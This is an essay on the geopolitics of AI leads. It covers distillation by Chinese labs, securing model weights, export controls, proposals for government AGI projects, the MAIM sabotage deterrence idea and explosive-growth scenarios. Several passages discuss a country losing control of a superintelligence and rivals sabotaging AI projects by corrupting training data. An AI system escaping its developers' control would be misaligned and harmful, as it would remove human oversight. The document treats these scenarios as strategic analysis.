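Leading laboratories also make the same discoveries independently. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation on October 26, 2026. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. If OpenAI had kept its refutation secret, Anthropic would still have had its own. According to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential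 Time Refutation*, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

This is strong evidence that companies with similar models can reach the same result at nearly the same time. It is weaker evidence about algorithmic secrets, because everyone in the field knew the question and checking a proof by computer takes little compute. A company trying to guess a rival's training method may not know what the method improves, and may need a large experiment to test its guess. The outsiders also already knew that the hypothesis was false and had a proof to simplify.

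Just knowing that something is possible is often a useful hint, as it was for Stalin after Hiroshima. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had released only limited information. But even a follower who fully understood a new model on the day it came out would have to train one, which Epoch AI assumes takes three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

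Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, but they move in both directions. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. It also doubts that hiring and imitation together could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Epoch AI thought distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helped followers most. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Models distilled from it scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights) and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Distilled models may do better on popular tests than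 in general use, and developers still have to do a lot of their own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI guessed that distillation shrinks a compute gap by several times, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. It concluded that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference, even by combining distillation with the other ways of catching up, but stressed that the evidence was limited.

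In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". That month, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. A Reuters investigation drawing on more than 300 Chinese documents described increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (AsiaOne, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*). One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with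 Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Constantin reports that tighter safeguards at American companies slowed Moonshot's work and were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November target for a new model. Moonshot then began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. So a company that restricts access to its models can delay a follower, but the delay may be short if another company sells something nearly as good.

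tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including by distillation and spying. Like the sheltered cyclist in Bostrom's comparison, a follower that depends on the leader's models may stay close while the leader sells them and fall back when it stops. A secret project that sold nothing would give its rivals nothing to distil, so today's lags may underestimate the lead it could hold.

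### Protecting a file and protecting an idea

A secret project would also have to guard against theft by foreign states. Model weights and algorithmic secrets need different protection. Weights are a very large file: Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A company can keep few copies, monitor the machines that hold them and limit how much data leaves those machines, although it needs many machines to serve customers.

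An algorithmic secret may be short enough to explain in conversation, and many employees may need to know it to do their jobs. Companies can vet staff and tell each team only what it needs, but this slows their research. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, but a stolen method may keep improving the thief's own models for years.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND set out five levels of security according to the attackers each should stop:

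| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The same states, when the target is a top priority |

RAND recommends, among other measures, keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving few people access to them. The higher security levels add protection for weights while a model is running, and level 5 requires very strict isolation from other networks. RAND expected that defending against the most capable states would take years of further investment, and that companies would need help from government security agencies.

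Companies' disclosures suggest that they started well short of this. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, and explicitly left out states that specifically targeted it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could discuss its most sensitive projects. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had taken the files in 2022 and 2023. A company may learn of a theft late or never, so a lack of reported thefts is poor evidence that its secrets are safe.

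### Would openness cost less than failed secrecy?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that closing American models to keep them from China wouldn't work. Rival states are good at espionage, he wrote, and most technology companies are far from able to stop them. Closed models would therefore leave a few large companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. The investor Marc Andreessen went further that year, saying he assumed China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night.

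Andreessen's assumption is hard to reconcile with the distillation campaigns. A developer that had Claude's weights could run Claude itself, and would have little reason to send millions of questions to Anthropic's servers. The campaigns don't disprove his assumption, though, because an intelligence agency might have the weights and not share them with private companies. Zuckerberg's weaker claim, that companies can't reliably keep secrets from a determined state, is consistent with what is known about their security.

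But secrecy can be useful even if it's temporary. The Soviet Union needed years to build a bomb even after its spies supplied a detailed description of the American one. AISI argues that the lag of open-weight models gives people who defend computer systems a few months to prepare before anyone can use the same hacking abilities without safeguards. Theft might give a model to one capable state, but publishing it gives it to every state and criminal group at once, and the developer can't take it back. The drawback of secrecy, as Zuckerberg described, is that outsiders can buy access to a closed model but can't freely study, modify or run it themselves.

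Meta also had less to lose from openness than the leaders did. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model it released with Zuckerberg's essay, was 71 days behind the best proprietary models by Raschka's count. Meta has since pulled back from openness. According to Epoch AI, it reportedly discussed abandoning its unreleased open-weight model Behemoth for a closed one, then reportedly planned a closed release for its next generation, and later said it would "eventually" offer open versions.

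## Could a government extend the lead, and would rivals let it?

Companies struggle to keep secrets from foreign intelligence services, so some people want a government to take charge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought American laboratories were developing the key methods for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people). He argued that within a few years those methods might provide as much advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that China could easily steal them. If China stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, he thought, it might even overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. Without government help, he didn't think a company could stop a determined state from stealing its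 secrets, and he expected the US government to take over AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028.

Government control does not guarantee secrecy, as the spies at Los Alamos showed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) puts AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, so if a government took over late, rivals might already have the secrets.

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He attributed this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. A lead in superintelligence might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before they could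 be used.

Aschenbrenner imagined a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 years the coalition had in the Gulf War, but a one-year lead would equal only ten, so progress would have to be even faster for one year to be enough. The coalition's troops were also much better trained. And it had spent years buying its guided bombs and stealth aircraft, whereas a country with a new design still has to build the weapons. In 1946, the United States had only nine atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner's answer was that robot factories would build the weapons quickly.

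### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI supplies under defence procurement rules. These proposals resemble the Manhattan Project in funding and urgency more than in secrecy.

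In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) objected to the plan. They pictured a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and missiles could hit it. They also thought the plan assumed that China would do nothing to prevent its own domination, or its destruction if the Americans lost control of their AI.

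Since then, the US government has mostly supervised private companies. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with comparisons to the Manhattan Project, applies AI to scientific research and isn't a programme to build AGI. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that the government used export controls to do this and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. The episode shows that the government can control who gets a frontier model without owning the laboratory, but not that it can keep the methods secret.

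### Withholding chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A lead kept this way doesn't depend on secrecy. Chinese developers can know how to train a model and still lack the computers to do it, much as Soviet physicists knew how to build a reactor before they had enough uranium. But the controls work less well against copying, because a developer that distils an American model or steals its weights benefits from compute that the American developer paid for.

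Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape the rules for using it. It credits democracies' large lead in compute to innovation and export controls, and says the main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic says Chinese companies get round the controls through smuggling and overseas data centres, and also distil American models. It thinks that if governments stopped both quickly, the United States and its allies could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028.

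The best evidence that the controls work is the size of the compute gap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Not all of the gap is due to the controls, since American companies also spend far more. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

A ninefold advantage in compute has nonetheless produced a lead of only months. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On those figures, copying through distillation has halved the US lead. However, Anthropic has a commercial interest in these estimates, and nobody can observe how well Chinese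 developers would have done with unlimited chips.

Parrack thinks compute will matter more as AI improves, because a country can use it to run more AI researchers, AI workers and experiments. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five companies split the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project.

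Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the export controls a failure in 2025. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but his argument that they push China to develop its own chips deserves an answer. Aschenbrenner also doubted that chips would hold China back for long. He thought China could train very good models on chips a generation or two old, and that electricity would eventually limit the largest clusters. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. If Aschenbrenner is right, export controls delay China while it builds factories, and their value depends on what happens during the delay.

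In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the goal of an American lead. He asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

### Spending part of the lead on safety

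A country that is ahead can slow down without falling behind. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead this way, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its AI was safe. He thought a two-month lead would be too short for that.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time well. But he would slow down only as much as possible without letting China catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). That week, President Trump also cited China when asked about slowing AI development.

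In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added proposals for legislation, including a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to improve future models. Amodei still opposed a full stop, because he didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to the worry about China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three bills to tighten controls on chips. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model.

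The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, modelled the effects of the proposals in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If China didn't slow down at all, the two-month delay would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead Chhabra described, and about two-thirds of the 93 days Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The longer delay would use up all 93 days. China would probably slow down somewhat, though, because its developers would have weaker American models to distil.

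Lifland objected that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He wanted the United States to pause, try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. Aschenbrenner thought such a treaty was fanciful, because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other responded. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that milder rules would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. Whether the United States can make AI safe without losing its lead therefore depends mainly on how strict the safety measures need to be.

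### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would prevent any country from getting far enough ahead to dominate. China would have reason to fear an American superintelligence whether or not the Americans could control it. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and governments that understand this to avoid making one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

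A rival could start with covert sabotage. Its spies would learn about a project, and then hackers or bribed employees could corrupt the project's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying the data centres wouldn't solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage the project.

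Rivals can deter a project only if they know that it exists. The buildings are hard to hide, and in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write that the scale of a superintelligence project would probably make secrecy impossible. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find that out, and write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. That may be true of companies today, but a government project with level 5 security would be much harder to penetrate. The rival's leaders also have to believe their spies, and Beria's doubts about the reports from Los Alamos show that they may not.

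It's also unclear what a rival should threaten to punish. Amodei notes that companies have for years used AI to make their chips run more efficiently, and a government could move from there towards AI that builds its own successors without crossing any obvious line. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that a decisive advantage depends on being far enough ahead, rather than on reaching a particular level of AI. A sensible red line would then have to limit the gap between two countries, which neither can measure well.

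Attacks might also fail, or lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to install many more. If cyberattacks only delay a project, its rivals have to choose between accepting the result and firing missiles at a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman point out that non-nuclear options could make a government more willing to attack, and that it might think a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. But the two sides might disagree about what counts as limited.

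Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff might not stay stable by itself, so they want governments to agree in advance on how escalation would work, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. These measures would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, but they require openness, and a government can't run a secret project in data centres that its rivals inspect. In September 2026 the United States and China took a much smaller step towards openness, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

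MAIM makes a stronger case that rivals would try to sabotage a project than that they would stop it safely. But even sabotage that failed to stop the project could use up its whole lead by delaying it a few months.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might go to war to stop it. The United States could avoid that risk only if China didn't understand what was at stake, which contradicts the assumptions; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely; or if China thought it could win the race itself, in which case the United States might lose.

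Winning would also be dangerous for the country that built the AI. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat that country's own forces if the country lost control of it. Whoever did control it would have enough power at home to end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

Whether two countries can avoid a race depends on how they rank the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* gives an example in which each country gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma: whatever its rival does, each country does better by racing, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. If the danger of losing control lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, a country that trusts its rival not to race does better by holding back, though it still does better by racing if its rival races. Katzke and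 Futerman think the race to superintelligence is this second kind of game, called a trust dilemma, and that countries could escape it if they could check each other's compliance with an agreement not to race.

Their conclusion depends on both governments seeing the dangers this way. A government that thinks it can control its AI, or that its rival won't respond, will still expect 4 points for racing alone. The argument also doesn't rule out competing for a smaller advantage. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the broader American policy of staying ahead of China in technology.

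### Could one country outgrow the world?

The leading country in AI might be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage without threats, theft or war. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether it could do so by growing its economy until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output.

This can't happen if all countries keep growing at the same steady rate. When output doubles every 30 years, a country one year ahead always produces about 2.3 percent more than an otherwise identical country behind it. But AI and robots can do the work of people, so an economy could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Growth could then get faster and faster. (Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.)

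In a simple version, output is proportional to 1/(T−t), where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. A follower one year behind has output proportional to 1/(T+1−t), so the leader's output is 1 + 1/(T−t) times the follower's.

| Time left before the leader's T | Leader's output relative to follower's | Time for leader's next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.25 times | 2 years |
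| 1 year | 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 months | 5 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 13 times | 2 weeks |

The follower stays exactly one year behind. In this model, a country can lead just because it is larger. One that starts out 25 percent larger, with four years to go, is already a year ahead.

No real economy reaches infinite output, and physical limits could stop the gap from growing long before output got close. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, even for robots. If output could never double faster than once a year, both countries would eventually grow at that speed, and a country with a one-year lead would settle at twice its rival's output. Davidson guessed that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though he thought much faster doubling was possible later.

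Trade sets another limit, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concluded that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thought the United States might reach that level, since its share would rise to about 70 percent if it grew as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country whose economy doubled every few months could make up the loss quickly.

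Davidson found copying the hardest objection to answer. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart instead of inventing the technology themselves. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, such as those in Germany, which have machines and workers that the AI needs, so many of the new robots would be built in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that profit its own companies. Davidson thought an alliance might do so to keep authoritarian countries behind, perhaps by extending today's chip controls, but he was unsure whether that would be enough.

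Like Bostrom, a commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought leaks would slow sharply once AIs did the research. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. It is plausible that leaks would slow while only the leader has such AI, but a follower with nearly equal AI could also use it to copy products faster.

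Davidson deliberately left out military intervention, a large omission. In the example above, the leader is only 25 percent ahead four years before T, so its rivals would have years to see the gap growing while they were still strong enough to act. Military force could also help the leader, which wouldn't need to outgrow its rivals if it could disarm them.

Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he put at about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its factories and robots would have to double every month. He thought this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company's own government would have strong reasons to stop it long before the nine months were up.
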